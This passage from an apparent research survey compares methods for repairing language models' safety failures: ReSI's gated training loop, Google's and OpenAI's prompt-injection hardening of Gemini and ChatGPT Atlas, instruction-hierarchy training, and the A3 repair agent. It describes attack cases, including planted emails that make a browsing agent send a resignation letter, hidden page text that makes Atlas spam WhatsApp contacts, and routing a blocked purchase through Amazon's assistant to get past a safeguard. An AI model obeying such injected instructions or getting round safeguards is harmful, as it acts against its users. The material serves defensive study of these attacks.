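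Samvelyan and colleagues expected more rounds to reduce the 39% further, but they stopped after one.

### ReSI: choosing a new training method each round

MART and Rainbow Teaming fix the training method in advance. *ReSI* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, October 2026) automates that choice too. The name stands for recursive safety improvement, though the recursion is limited. The model changes from round to round, but the search procedure and the rules for accepting an update stay the same.

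A round begins with three automated attack methods, called DARWIN, JailbreakSkill and MAGIC. They take harmful requests from WildJailbreak's training data and turn them into attacks on the current model, Mₜ. The attack dataset for the round, Dₜ, contains only the attempts that worked:

Rₜ = all pairs (x, y) of an attack x and the response y that Mₜ gives to it

Dₜ = the pairs in Rₜ for which Unsafe(x, y) = 1

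The program collects Dₜ again in every round, so Dₜ contains the current model's failures, including any that the last update introduced. GPT-4o scores each response from 1 to 5, and only a 5, meaning complete compliance with the request, counts as unsafe. A response that contains explicitly prohibited content but doesn't fully carry out the request gets a 4. The final safety tests use the same cutoff, so their attack success rates leave out some responses that many people would call failures.

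Next, the program looks for a training recipe. A recipe specifies which attacks to use, how to train on them, how much other data to mix in, and settings such as the learning rate. The program chooses among three training methods. One fine-tunes the model on matched harmful and harmless requests, following the A3 agent, which this report covers later. Another teaches the model to criticize responses and judge whether they are safe. The third uses reinforcement learning to reward safe responses to harmful requests and full, safe answers to harmless ones.

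Testing every combination at full size would require too many resources, so the program first runs short trials, usually with 512 successful attacks from one source. It then moves up to two recipes on to full training. If the resulting model refuses too many harmless prompts, the program adds benign counterparts. If the model gets worse at following instructions, the program adds general data or trains more gently. GPT-4o chooses among these permitted changes.

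### The gate, and one round in detail

A candidate model, M′, can replace Mₜ only if it passes all three parts of a gate. M₀ is the model as it was before the first round:

- attack success rate of M′ < attack success rate of Mₜ
- benign compliance of M′ ≥ benign compliance of M₀ − 3 percentage points
- instruction following of M′ ≥ instruction following of M₀ − 3 percentage points

Benign compliance is the share of XSTest's safe prompts that the model answers in full. If several candidates pass, the one with the largest safety gain becomes the next model. If none passes, the loop stops.

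The gate compares safety with the previous round but compares the other two measures with the original model. *Safin-1.5* (2026), a technical report on a model trained with ReSI, explains that small losses would otherwise add up. If these measures were also compared only with the previous round, a model could lose three points in each of three rounds, pass every time, and end up nine points worse.

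Zheng and colleagues describe one round in detail, the second for Qwen3.6-27B. By then, few WildJailbreak attacks worked on the model. When fewer than 5% succeed, the gate switches to H-CoT, a harder test that inserts false reasoning into the prompt to disrupt the model's own reasoning about safety. The figures are percentages.

| Version | WildJailbreak attacks that succeed | H-CoT attacks that succeed | Safe prompts refused | Instruction-following score |
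|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short trial, 1,022 examples | 0 | 16 | 0.4 | 90 |
| Full fine-tuning, 4,092 examples | 2.3 | 26 | 2 | 92 |
| After reinforcement learning | 0 | 4 | 2 | 96 |

The model trained on four times as many examples was less safe, though the data mixture and the length of training had also changed. It also failed the gate because its instruction-following score fell more than three points below the original model's 98%. The program used it as the starting point for reinforcement learning, which improved safety and instruction following. The version saved after 20 steps passed the gate and became the new model. H-CoT attacks succeeded twice as often on the version saved after 50 steps.

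A developer with a fixed recipe might have stopped at the second row. But choosing the best of many versions also favors those that scored well by chance, particularly when the tests are small. By default, the gate uses either 128 WildJailbreak requests or 50 H-CoT requests, plus 50 XSTest prompts and 50 instruction-following prompts. A version passes with one extra XSTest refusal, a drop of two points, but fails with two, a drop of four.

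### Results after the last accepted round

Zheng and colleagues ran the loop on four open models. The table shows percentages before the first round and after the last accepted round. MMLU-Pro is a harder version of the MMLU exam.

| Model | Rounds accepted | WildJailbreak attacks | H-CoT attacks | X-Teaming attacks | XSTest safe prompts refused | MMLU-Pro score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 2 | 11.1 → 0.5 | 72 → 4 | 80.5 → 17.0 | 4.0 → 1.2 | 85.7 → 84.9 |
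| Ministral | 2 | 85.2 → 2.6 | 98 → 18 | 100 → 27.7 | 4.0 → 6.8 | 73.4 → 70.1 |
| DeepSeek | 3 | 35.2 → 0.7 | 100 → 0 | 98.7 → 37.7 | 3.6 → 1.6 | 87.2 → 86.3 |
| Safin-1 | 1 | 2.1 → 0.4 | 82 → 6 | 64.8 → 43.4 | 11.6 → 14.4 | 77.1 → 79.4 |

X-Teaming provides the strongest evidence because it played no part in training or in choosing between candidates. In this attack, several models plan a conversation of up to seven turns and adjust their approach based on the target's responses. The H-CoT results are weaker evidence because the requests used in the gate overlap with those in the final test. For instance, Qwen's final score of 4% equals the score that helped select that version. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge the overlap, which also affects XSTest and instruction following.

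For the first three models, the repairs removed 96% to 98% of failures on WildJailbreak but 62% to 79% on X-Teaming. For Safin-1, they removed 83% and 33%. As with Rainbow Teaming, an adaptive attack found many failures that the fixed test missed. ReSI's gains on X-Teaming are still impressive, because X-Teaming differs much more from the training attacks than a second run of the same search would. GPT-5.6-Luna, the best of four leading models tested for comparison, failed on 56.7% of X-Teaming's targets, more than any of the repaired models.

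Over-refusal rose for two models and fell for two. DeepSeek's may have fallen because benign examples made up 52% of its training data in the third round, up from 15% in the first two. ReSI can also train on benign counterparts that resemble jailbreaks, but neither the gate nor the final tests measure how often models refuse such prompts.

General skills mostly held up. Ministral lost the most, dropping about five points on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, in addition to the three points on MMLU-Pro. The gate could not have detected this because it checks instruction following but not knowledge or reasoning.

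MAGIC can also serve as a complete training method, in which an attacker and a defender improve together. Its results suggest why choosing a recipe for each model may help. MAGIC made Qwen exactly as resistant to X-Teaming as ReSI did, but Qwen refused 8.0% of safe prompts after MAGIC and 1.2% after ReSI. On DeepSeek, MAGIC cut the success rate of WildJailbreak attacks from 35.2% to 20.7%, but X-Teaming's success rate fell only from 98.7% to 97.5%.

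It is harder to tell how much repetition helped. Safin-1 had only one accepted round, so all its improvement came from one repair. For the other three models, Zheng and colleagues do not report final test scores after each round or how many attacks succeeded at the start of each round. The second figure would show whether the loop was running out of failures to find. The loop stopped because no new candidate passed the gate, and X-Teaming attacks still succeeded against the finished models on 17% to 43% of targets.

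### ReSI in use: Safin-1.5

Further training can also undo earlier repairs. Shanghai AI Laboratory, which develops the Safin models, showed this by making Safin-1 unlearn hazardous biology and then giving it more ordinary training. Its accuracy on a four-option multiple-choice test of the subject fell from 82.6% to 56.9% after the unlearning, then returned to 81.7% after the further training. For Safin-1.5, the developers instead moved the knowledge into separate parts of the network that they could delete before release. ReSI trains the complete network but attacks and tests the version without those parts, because only that version is released. After ReSI, the released version scored 43.7% on the biology test.

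*Safin-1.5* mainly compares its model with Safin-1. X-Teaming's success rate fell from 64.8% to 32.1%, and refusals of XSTest's safe prompts rose only slightly, from 11.6% to 13.2%. But these figures combine the effects of ReSI with those of the new architecture and its accompanying training. A separate comparison starts from the restructured model just before ReSI. It has no X-Teaming result, but H-CoT's success rate fell from 64% to 14%. Refusals of safe prompts rose from 4.8% to 13.2%, and the instruction-following score dropped from 92.6% to 87.1%. ReSI therefore added much more over-refusal than the main comparison suggests. The A3 method on its own also reduced H-CoT's success rate to 14%, with 15.2% of safe prompts refused, but the instruction-following score fell to 72.5%. ReSI's main advantage over A3 here was that it preserved instruction following better.

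Refusals rose by 8.4 percentage points, nearly three times what the gate normally allows. The model may have passed because the gate uses only 50 XSTest prompts. If the starting model answers 48 of them, a candidate that refuses 13.2% of the full set would still have roughly a 7% chance of passing on a random 50, and the program may test many candidates. A larger set of safe prompts would make such mistakes rarer, and a developer could also run the full set on the winning candidate before accepting it.

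## Repairing deployed agents against prompt injection: Gemini and ChatGPT Atlas

An attacker can hide instructions in an email, web page or shared document that an agent reads while doing its job, and the agent then obeys them as if its user had written them. Researchers call this indirect prompt injection, to distinguish it from attacks that the user types. For example, a user might ask for a summary of unread email, and the agent might forward tax documents to a stranger because one of the emails contained an instruction to do so.

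Prompt injection is harder to describe in training data than the earlier failure categories. A request for a poison recipe is harmful whoever makes it, but "send this file to the following address" is an ordinary request from the user and an attack when it comes from a stranger's email. The model therefore has to keep track of who wrote each instruction. When it finds a planted instruction, it should ignore it and finish the user's task rather than refuse. Refusing would leave the user without the help they asked for, and would let anyone able to send an email stop the agent from working.

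### How Google DeepMind turned attacks into training data

Google's Gemini models can call tools, which are functions for tasks such as searching a mailbox or sending a message. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) describes Google DeepMind's attempts to protect these models.

Google DeepMind first tried defenses that leave the model unchanged. One, spotlighting, marks outside text so the model can tell it from instructions. Another, self-reflection, has the model check its own behavior. Its 2025 announcement of the work, *Advancing Gemini's security safeguards*, reports that such defenses significantly reduced the success of basic attacks. They were much less effective against adaptive attacks, in which a program tries an injection, observes how the defended model responds and revises it.

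The researchers then used their automated attacks to retrain the model. They assembled a large set of realistic scenarios and used the attacking program to generate injections that obtained sensitive information. In each example, the correct response carried out the user's original request and ignored the injection. They trained Gemini 2.5 on these examples using both supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

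This choice of response gives some protection against over-refusal, because a model that stops work when it sees an injection has also given the wrong answer. But it doesn't teach the model which instructions in a document to follow. If every instruction in the retrieved text is an attack, a model can fit the training data perfectly by learning to ignore all instructions in retrieved text. It would then fail when a user asked it to install a program by following the manual. The benign counterparts for this category are documents with instructions the user wants followed, and Google DeepMind mentions none in its announcement.

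### Replayed and adapted attacks on Gemini

When the researchers replayed existing attacks, the repair cut the success rate from 92% to 18%, removing about 80% of these failures.

The researchers also adapted their attacks to the repaired model. Their highest success rate was 94.6%, on a tool they had left out of the training data. That result is not typical, but it is the experiment's closest equivalent to a test on a held-out variant. Agents in real products regularly gain new tools, and the training evidently gave little protection for at least one unfamiliar tool against an attacker who could adapt.

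The paper also gives an average reduction in attack success of 47%, meaning 47 percentage points. If attacks had succeeded 80% of the time, this drop would leave 33%, while a proportional cut of 47% would leave about 42%. The figure compares Gemini 2.0 with Gemini 2.5, which differ in much more than this training. A newer model might resist more attacks because it better understands what its user wants. To isolate the effect of the repair, the researchers would have to compare two versions of Gemini 2.5, one trained with the adversarial examples and one without.

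There is less evidence about ordinary performance. Google DeepMind says the training did not significantly affect normal tasks, but the only capability figure in the paper's main text is a score from LMArena, a site where people compare two chatbots' answers and vote for the better one. These votes are weak evidence of whether an agent still follows a legitimate instruction in a calendar invitation.

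Google has since made the process continuous for Workspace, its suite of office software. *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* (Gavish, 2026) describes a catalog of attacks from human and automated red-teaming, paid reports by outside researchers, and public disclosures. Staff reproduce each new attack, check for duplicates, and classify it by technique and impact. A program then generates variants, which Google splits into training and validation sets. Google uses the variants to retrain its guard models, rewrite those models' instructions, and harden Gemini itself.

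Both sets expand the same cataloged attacks, so the validation set contains held-out instances but no new kinds of attack. Google also simulates attacks on Gmail, Docs and other products with a defense switched on and then off, which is the right comparison for isolating the effect of an update, but Gavish does not publish the results. The only figure is a 75% increase in synthetic data generation, which measures how much data the process produces. Gavish claims that attacks now succeed less often and that Gemini is as efficient as before on routine work, but gives no numbers for either claim.

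### The attacker that OpenAI trained against ChatGPT Atlas

OpenAI's Atlas was a web browser with a built-in agent that could view pages, click and type on the user's behalf. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes how the company attacked and repaired this agent after its release.

OpenAI trained the attacker, a language model, by reinforcement learning, rewarding it when an injection works. Before finalizing an attack, the attacker can send a draft to a simulator, which runs the browsing agent on it and returns the agent's full reasoning and actions. The attacker then uses these to revise the injection. This feedback is much more informative than learning only whether the attack worked. OpenAI doesn't show the agent's full reasoning to outsiders, so its own attacker has an advantage over real ones.

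In OpenAI's demonstration, the attacker plants an email in the user's inbox. When the user later asks for an out-of-office reply, the agent reads the planted email and sends the user's chief executive a resignation letter instead. Reinforcement learning suits attacks like this because the attacker gets no clear signal of success until the agent does harm, which may take many steps.

OpenAI responds to new attacks in two ways. It trains updated versions of the agent against its best attacker, concentrating on attacks that currently work, to teach them to ignore planted instructions and keep to the user's intent. It also studies how each attack unfolded and adjusts the surrounding safeguards, such as monitoring and the safety instructions it gives the model. When people use new techniques against the product, OpenAI can imitate those techniques and put them through the same process.

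A new class of attacks found this way led OpenAI to release a retrained agent to all Atlas users in December 2025. OpenAI says the attacker found strategies that had not appeared in its human red teaming or in outside reports, and could direct an agent through harmful tasks lasting tens or even hundreds of steps. OpenAI describes the process as "showing early promise", and its account does not support a much stronger conclusion about the repair, because it does not report attack success rates before or after retraining, results from a fresh attack on the retrained agent, the false alarm rate, or performance on ordinary tasks.

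The most useful addition would be to train a new attacker from scratch against the updated agent, with the same access and compute. If that attacker failed, OpenAI would have better grounds for saying that attacks now take more resources.

### Teaching a model whose instructions take priority

OpenAI has published numbers for a related method on a different model. In *IH-Challenge*, Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-5-Mini to follow an instruction hierarchy, which ranks the sources of instructions so the model knows which to follow when they conflict. System messages rank highest, followed by developer messages, user messages and tool outputs, where most prompt injections arrive.

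The rule is precise. Start with every possible response, then go down the ranking. Let Bᵢ₋₁ be the responses still allowed after the higher-ranked messages, and Cᵢ the responses that satisfy the next message:

Bᵢ = the responses in both Bᵢ₋₁ and Cᵢ, if there are any; otherwise Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁

The model follows a lower-ranked instruction unless it conflicts with a higher-ranked one. This rule preserves legitimate instructions in documents, but read literally, it also allows some attacks. For example, an injected instruction to forward an email to a stranger doesn't conflict with the user's request to summarize it. The model can reject the injected instruction only if it infers that the user didn't want anything sent to anyone, or if a higher-ranked message forbids it.

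The training tasks are simple, such as keeping a PIN secret or replying in a particular format, so that a failure reflects a mistake about priorities rather than the difficulty of the task. A short program grades each response because the trained model might learn to fool a language-model judge. During training, a second model without safety guardrails writes the conflicting message. It tests drafts on the current version of GPT-5-Mini and revises them, so the attacks become harder as the target improves.

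Some tasks are benign counterparts, where refusing counts as a failure. For example, the system message might include a password and a note that it is not confidential, and the attacker then makes a harmless request look forbidden. A model that refuses whenever a password appears earns no reward on these tasks. Scores in the table are percentages, and higher is better in every row.

| Measure | Before | After |
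|---|---|---|
| Resistance to people who adapted their attacks | 63.8 | 88.2 |
| Average robustness on 16 benchmarks | 84.1 | 94.1 |
| Harmless tasks like those in training | 79 | 100 |
| Harmless tasks from TensorTrust, a separate dataset | 91 | 90 |
| GPQA Diamond, difficult science questions | 83 | 83 |
| Chat answers preferred to those of OpenAI's o1 model | 71 | 66 |
| User preference score | 46 | 40 |

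The first row is the best evidence because the attackers were people who could respond to the model. Their success rate fell by about two-thirds, from 36.2% to 11.8%. Training on the benign counterparts eliminated over-refusal on tasks like those in training, but not on TensorTrust. The model did not become noticeably more cautious there, though, as it might have if trained on attacks alone.

The repair also had uneven effects on separate tests of conflicting instructions. The model's score rose from 84% to 95% when the user contradicted the system message and from 83% to 95% when the user contradicted the developer, but it stayed at 86% when the developer contradicted the system message. Guo and colleagues call the losses in chat quality slight, but a company might still hesitate to release a model whose answers users like less, even if it resists attacks well.

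The trained model got a nearly perfect score on an internal prompt-injection test. But that test is a fixed set of attacks, so it has the same weakness as the replayed attacks on Gemini. Automated researchers in a later case face a similar problem when they train a model against a single prompt-injection benchmark.

### What outside testers found in 2026

Outsiders continued to get past Atlas's defenses. In June, Mascellino (2026) reported in *Researchers Trick AI Browsers Into Leaking Credentials* that the security company LayerX had bypassed the guardrails of several AI browsers, including Atlas and Perplexity's Comet.

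Zenity, another security firm, presented a broader study in August. Gulf News' *WhatsApp warning* describes a demonstration in which the user asked Atlas to sign up for a newsletter, and hidden text on the page made the agent message all of the user's WhatsApp contacts. The message invited them to sign up too, so the attack could spread. Zenity found more than 20 security problems in products from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and Perplexity, and considered Atlas the best protected of those it tested.

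Zenity had reported its findings to OpenAI in January, weeks after the December update, and OpenAI replied that it had strengthened Atlas since then. The demonstrations therefore show that Atlas still had weaknesses around that time, but not that later repairs failed. They also don't establish a success rate, because an attack that works once in a controlled demonstration might work on nearly every attempt or on very few.

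Safeguards that watch for a particular action can fail when an agent asks another system to perform it. OpenAI's protections stopped Atlas from completing a purchase on Amazon. Gulf News reports that the researchers then had Atlas ask Amazon's shopping assistant to finish the purchase, which it did. Retraining Atlas would not have changed how Amazon's assistant responded.

Browser agents also weaken the same-origin policy, which stops one website from reading another's data, because an agent signed in to both sites can carry information between them. Darinor's *The Same-Origin Policy Is Only as Strong as Your Browser Agent* (2026) describes tests by University of Washington researchers on seven browsers with agents. In four of them, an injection on one page could make the agent read data from another site.

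OpenAI has since withdrawn Atlas. *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic work* gives August 9, 2026 as the browser's last day and says its agent features were moving into ChatGPT and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Tests of Atlas are now a historical record, and the products that replaced it need their own tests.

### The cost of caution in an agent

A chatbot over-refuses by declining a harmless question. An agent can also over-refuse by ignoring instructions the user wanted it to follow, or by asking for permission too often. Many ordinary tasks involve following instructions in a document, such as filling in a form according to its notes or working through a list of jobs emailed by a manager. An agent that treats all such text as suspect is safe from injections but can't do these tasks.

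Small error rates also add up over a long task. If an agent wrongly stops at 1% of its steps, and each step is independent, it will interrupt about 39% of 50-step tasks at least once (1 − 0.99⁵⁰). This agent would look excellent in a test of single steps, so developers need to measure how many whole tasks it completes without unnecessary interruptions. The guard in the StepSafe experiments has the same problem because it checks every action.

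OpenAI designed its agents to ask the user for confirmation before serious actions, such as sending an email or completing a purchase. This is a sensible safeguard, but it works only if people read the requests. If one outgoing email in 10,000 results from an injection, a user who must approve every email will see 9,999 legitimate requests for each bad one, and most people would stop reading long before that. Asking more often can therefore make each request less effective as well as more annoying.

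OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) proposes a narrower use of confirmation. OpenAI observed that the most effective real attacks had come to resemble the tricks people use on each other, giving plausible business reasons instead of an obvious command. One such attack, which outside researchers reported in 2025, worked in 50% of tests. Filters that screen incoming text usually miss these attacks, because spotting one is as hard as spotting a lie, often without the necessary context. OpenAI therefore argues that developers should limit what a deceived agent can do, just as a company limits the refunds a customer-service worker can give.

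Safe Url, one of OpenAI's safeguards, checks whether the agent is about to send a third party something it learned in the conversation. If so, it either shows the user the information and asks for approval, or blocks the transfer and tells the agent to find another way to continue. Because Safe Url responds to where information is going and not to suspicious wording, an agent can read a strange email without interrupting the user. OpenAI says the model's safety training stops most attacks of this kind earlier and that the remaining cases are rare. It doesn't report how often Safe Url intervenes or how many of those interventions stop legitimate work.

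OpenAI also advised users to keep the Atlas agent logged out of their accounts where possible and to give it specific tasks instead of asking it to review their email and do whatever was needed. Both precautions reduce the damage an injection can do, but users lose some of the convenience that leads them to use an agent.

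## From one bad answer to a map of its category: the A3 agent

Google and OpenAI ran large attack programs to collect training data for their agents. A3 (Automated Alignment Agent), which Zhang, Sleight and Benton (2026) developed in the Anthropic Fellows Program, needs only one example of a model behaving badly. It looks for what triggered the failure, writes training data and fine-tunes the model with little human help. The Rapid Response experiments also expanded a single jailbreak into many variants, but those variants kept the same strategy and changed the harmful request. A3 changes the description of the failure itself to find out how far the category extends.

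### Petri finds failures and Bloom measures them

The first bad answer can come from an audit or from logs of real conversations. Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) introduced a free tool for such audits. A researcher gives a language model, called the auditor, a short instruction, such as to play a hospital patient who believes their doctor is poisoning them. The auditor then plays that role in a conversation with the target model. It can also simulate tools for the target to use, or rewind the conversation to try a different approach. A judge model scores the transcript on 36 qualities by default, including deception of the user and self-preservation.

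An audit like this can show that a failure exists, but not how common it is. Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025) built a second tool, *Bloom*, to measure that. Given a description of one behavior, Bloom uses language models to analyze it, invent scenarios that might bring it out, run them with the target model, and score each result from 1 to 10. The failure rate is usually the share of results that score 7 or more. The best judge they tested, Claude Opus 4.1, ranked 40 transcripts much as people did (a correlation of 0.86), although the researchers had refined the judging instructions partly by studying that model's mistakes.

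A3 uses Bloom to write queries for both training and testing.

### How one answer becomes 2,200 queries

A3 first has a model analyze the bad answer and propose a hypothesis about what in the query caused it. A hypothesis describes a group of queries that should trigger the failure, so it works like a small failure category. Each new hypothesis makes at most two changes to an existing one, which can be to the query's structure or its topic.

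In an invented example, a model correctly answers that Canberra is the capital of Australia, then switches to Sydney when the user objects. A3's first hypothesis might be that the model gives in when a user rejects a correct answer about geography. A second could add that the user claims to be a teacher, and a third could keep that claim but change the subject to medicine. If the model gives in far more often to users who claim to be teachers than to other users, A3 has a reason to test users who claim to be doctors or lawyers.

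For each hypothesis, Bloom generates 20 harmful queries, and A3 replaces the harmful elements to make 20 benign counterparts. "Harmful" here means only that the query is meant to trigger the failure. In the benign version of the Canberra example, the model first answers Sydney and the user rightly objects, so the model should change its answer. Without the benign queries, training could produce a model that never admits a mistake.

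The agent proposes each new hypothesis after looking at all the earlier ones, along with sample queries and two rates for each. One is the failure rate on harmful queries. The other is the false positive rate, the share of benign queries on which the model is too defensive. For each kind of failure, Zhang and colleagues ran ten iterations, which produced five to six hypotheses each on average:

10 iterations × 5.5 hypotheses = 55 hypotheses

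55 hypotheses × (20 harmful + 20 benign queries) = 2,200 queries

Twenty queries give only a rough estimate of a failure rate. If a model fails on ten of them, its true rate for that hypothesis could be anywhere from about 27% to 73%. The agent can therefore tell a serious weakness from a negligible one, but it can't reliably rank two serious ones.

A3 then assigns 70% of the data to training, 20% to validation and 10% to a final test. The training and validation queries come from the same hypotheses, so the validation set contains held-out instances. The final test uses about five or six hypotheses that are new to the repaired model. An agent picks ones that differ clearly from the rest, such as the most complicated, so the test set contains held-out variants. This is stricter than a random split, which would put queries from every hypothesis into training.

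### Tuning the repair

A second agent trains the model by supervised fine-tuning with LoRA. It chooses the size and scaling of LoRA's added matrices, the learning rate, the number of passes through the data, the weight of each hypothesis, and the share of general training data. After each run, it adjusts these settings based on the results. Zhang and colleagues gave it 30 attempts per failure.

The agent had three targets:

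- a failure rate below 5%
- a loss of no more than 1% on capability benchmarks
- the lowest false positive rate possible within those limits

ReSI's gate, by contrast, accepts any improvement in safety, so a model can pass while still failing often.

The general data protect against catastrophic forgetting, in which training on a narrow task damages skills the model already had. Fine-tuning changes the model's weights to lower the loss on the training examples. If those examples all concern sycophancy, a change that ruins the model's mathematics doesn't raise the loss. Zhang and colleagues therefore added prompts from DOLCI, a general instruction dataset, paired with answers the target model had given before the repair. Training on these answers encourages the model to keep answering ordinary requests as it did before.

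### Three failures in one small model

Zhang and colleagues tested A3 mainly on Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model.

| Failure | Harmful query | Benign counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | The user rejects a correct answer | The user corrects a wrong answer |
| Political bias | The user asks about a political topic, and the model should present opposing views | The user asks a factual or apolitical question, and the model should answer without hedging |
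| Nested jailbreak | The prompt combines several simple jailbreak techniques to request harmful content | A similar prompt asks a safe question |

Claude Sonnet 4 judged the responses. Its prompt specified whether each query was harmful and what the model should have done, to make judging easier.

A3 reduced the failure rate for all three. On the set-aside sycophancy hypotheses, the repaired model failed on 5.3% of harmful queries and had a false positive rate of 1.1%. That failure rate is slightly above the 5% target, but the test had only roughly 100 harmful queries, so 5.3% is five or six failures and the true rate could be anywhere from about 2% to 12%.

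A3 can also leave the model's weights unchanged and choose 20 examples to put in the prompt. This was much less effective, with 35% failures and 2.3% false positives on the same hypotheses.

Zhang and colleagues report that the repaired Qwen did better on the generated tests than GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, two much more capable models. Only Qwen had trained on A3's examples of the desired behavior, which makes the result less impressive.

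For nested jailbreaks, they also tried a method that doesn't adapt. They used Bloom to write ten times as many prompts as they needed, kept the tenth that drew the worst responses from the model, rewrote those responses to be safe, and trained on the result.

| Non-adaptive method, nested jailbreaks | Failure rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Validation queries | 19% | 8.3% |
| Set-aside hypotheses | 12.7% | 0.9% |

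Both failure rates are well above the target, and the validation result was far from A3's best combinations of low failure and false-positive rates. Zhang and colleagues expect that A3 did better because it searches adaptively for hypotheses and adjusts the training mix, but this comparison changes both at once.

A second comparison used A3's own data without the tuning agent. It kept the settings fixed and drew queries from the hypotheses at random, with five different proportions of harmful and benign queries. A3 outperformed this method too, although A3 had 30 attempts to find a good result and the random method had five.

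### 5% on one sycophancy test and 42% on another

The repair had a smaller effect on tests that A3 had not generated. Scores are percentages.

| Test | Before repair | After sycophancy repair | After political repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside sycophancy benchmark (lower is better) | 68.0 | 42.0 | Not reported |
| Outside political neutrality benchmark (higher is better) | 45.7 | Not reported | 70.4 |
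| MMLU-Pro | 52.9 | 52.4 | 52.4 |
| GPQA | 31.5 | 33.5 | 31.2 |

The improvements in the first two rows are real, since they far exceed the margins of error of about 2.5 points. But the repair removed only 38% of the sycophancy measured by the outside benchmark, and the remaining rate was about eight times the rate on A3's own set-aside hypotheses. The margins are also too wide to detect a one-percentage-point loss in capability, so these results can't confirm that A3 met its 1% limit.

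Part of the gap may come from differences in the questions and the scoring. A3's sycophancy data consist mainly of conversations in which a user rejects an earlier answer, while an outside benchmark can test other ways of agreeing too readily. Gupta and colleagues warn that Bloom's scenarios are unlikely to match those in existing benchmarks and that direct comparisons are unreliable. The 42% therefore doesn't prove the 5.3% wrong, but it does suggest that hypotheses derived from one bad answer, by making one or two changes at a time, covered only part of what other researchers count as sycophancy.

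Zhang and colleagues also trained Qwen on an older sycophancy dataset from other researchers. The model became more sycophantic on A3's tests and did worse on the outside benchmark, so they conclude that A3's data are more comprehensive and generalize better. The older data may have been at a disadvantage, though, because Zhang and colleagues reused the settings that worked best for A3's data instead of tuning new ones.

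### Can hypotheses from one generator test the whole category?

The set-aside hypotheses are a fair test of whether the model learned more than the particular descriptions in its training data, but a weaker test of whether it stopped being sycophantic, because the same process generated both sets.

Training on Bloom's queries could teach a model to stand firm only when a user writes like a language model. Anthropic found that Petri's auditor used "curious" 233 times as often as real users did and asked 5.8 times as many questions per message. If Bloom's queries have a similar style, the trained model could pass tests on the set-aside hypotheses, whose queries share that style, and still give in to real people.

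The choice of generator also affects what the queries are about. When Gupta and colleagues compared models for inventing political questions, GPT-5 produced largely neutral ones, while Grok 4 produced more with a Democratic slant than any other model. If a political repair used the same generator for training and testing, both sets of questions would have the same slant, so the test could not reveal it. Anthropic also found that current models are poor at inventing realistic scenarios from scratch but good at varying one that a person supplies. A3 relies mainly on varying supplied scenarios, so it is better suited to exploring the area around a known failure than to finding distant forms of it.

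The non-adaptive method provides some evidence on how hard the set-aside hypotheses are. It trained on separate prompts from Bloom, not on A3's validation queries or the set-aside hypotheses, and it did better on the set-aside hypotheses than on the validation queries. Given the size of the two sets, the difference in failure rates could be chance, but chance is a less likely explanation for the false positive rate, which was about nine times lower on the set-aside hypotheses. For nested jailbreaks, at least, hypotheses chosen for being different were not necessarily harder.

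A3's first agent, which searched for hypotheses that made the original model fail, could provide a better test by running the same search on the repaired model. In the Rainbow Teaming experiment, a fresh attack of this kind found many failures that the held-out prompts had missed. Zhang and colleagues do not report running this search on the repaired model.

A test from a different source would address the problem of style. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) use such a test, checking each repair on a benchmark that the agents designing the repair never see.

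### Forgetting depends on the model

A3 was much less effective on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the other model Zhang and colleagues tried to repair. On sycophancy, the failure rate fell by a little more than 2% and the false positive rate by about 6%. The agent had put 85% of the training budget into general data to prevent forgetting, leaving 15% for the repair.

There was good reason for this caution. When Zhang and colleagues trained Llama with the fixed settings they had used for the random mix on Qwen, including 15% general data, its MMLU-Pro score fell from 46% to 12%. Most questions in that exam have ten possible answers, so 12% is close to guessing. The model may have stopped answering in the expected format rather than lost the knowledge, but either would make it useless to most people.

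A recipe that was safe for one model ruined another of similar size, which is the best argument for having an agent choose the settings. The Llama result suggests that tuning also has limits, because the agent could protect the model's skills or repair its sycophancy but did not find settings that did both well. Zhang and colleagues recommend mixing safety data into a model's general post-training instead of adding it to a finished model. That may well reduce forgetting, but a developer would have to repeat much of the post-training for each repair, losing the speed that makes A3 attractive.

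Zheng and colleagues later compared ReSI with A3, so there are outside results for A3 on four newer and larger models. The table shows percentages before and after A3.

| Model | WildJailbreak attacks that succeed | X-Teaming attacks that succeed | XSTest safe prompts refused | MMLU-Pro score | Instruction-following score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 11.1 → 4.6 | 80.5 → 64.2 | 4.0 → 8.4 | 85.7 → 85.0 | 94.5 → 95.0 |
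| Ministral | 85.2 → 20.4 | 100 → 95.6 | 4.0 → 9.6 | 73.4 → 68.7 | 86.5 → 81.8 |
| DeepSeek | 35.2 → 1.7 | 98.7 → 57.2 | 3.6 → 7.6 | 87.2 → 86.1 | 95.8 → 93.9 |
| Safin-1 | 2.1 → 0.7 | 64.8 → 58.5 | 11.6 → 15.2 | 77.1 → 77.4 | 90.1 → 86.1 |

As with sycophancy, A3 worked much better on one test of the category than on another. It removed 59% to 95% of the failures on WildJailbreak, but only 4% to 42% on X-Teaming, whose attackers adapt to the model over several turns.

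Refusals of safe prompts rose by 3.6 to 5.6 percentage points on every model. Zhang and colleagues had measured false positives only on queries that A3 generated, where the sycophancy repair had a rate of 1.1%. A model that handles A3's benign queries well evidently won't always do as well on harmless prompts from other sources.

Forgetting again varied between models. Qwen lost almost nothing, while Ministral lost about five points on both capability tests in the table. Ministral also scored lower on both after training with MAGIC and with ReSI itself, so the cause is probably the model more than A3. Safin-1 kept its knowledge but scored four points lower on following instructions, a loss that MMLU-Pro and GPQA, the two benchmarks in the original A3 experiments, were not designed to detect.

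These results do not replicate the original ones. Zheng and colleagues tested jailbreaks, not sycophancy or political bias, ran each comparison once, and had an interest in showing their own method was better. But they did find A3's style of training useful. Every update ReSI accepted for DeepSeek and Safin-1 used it. After three such rounds, X-Teaming succeeded against DeepSeek 37.7% of the time, compared with 57.2% after A3 alone. The improvement may come from the new attacks collected before each round or from ReSI's choice among several candidates.

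## Choosing what to measure: automated researchers repair ten failures

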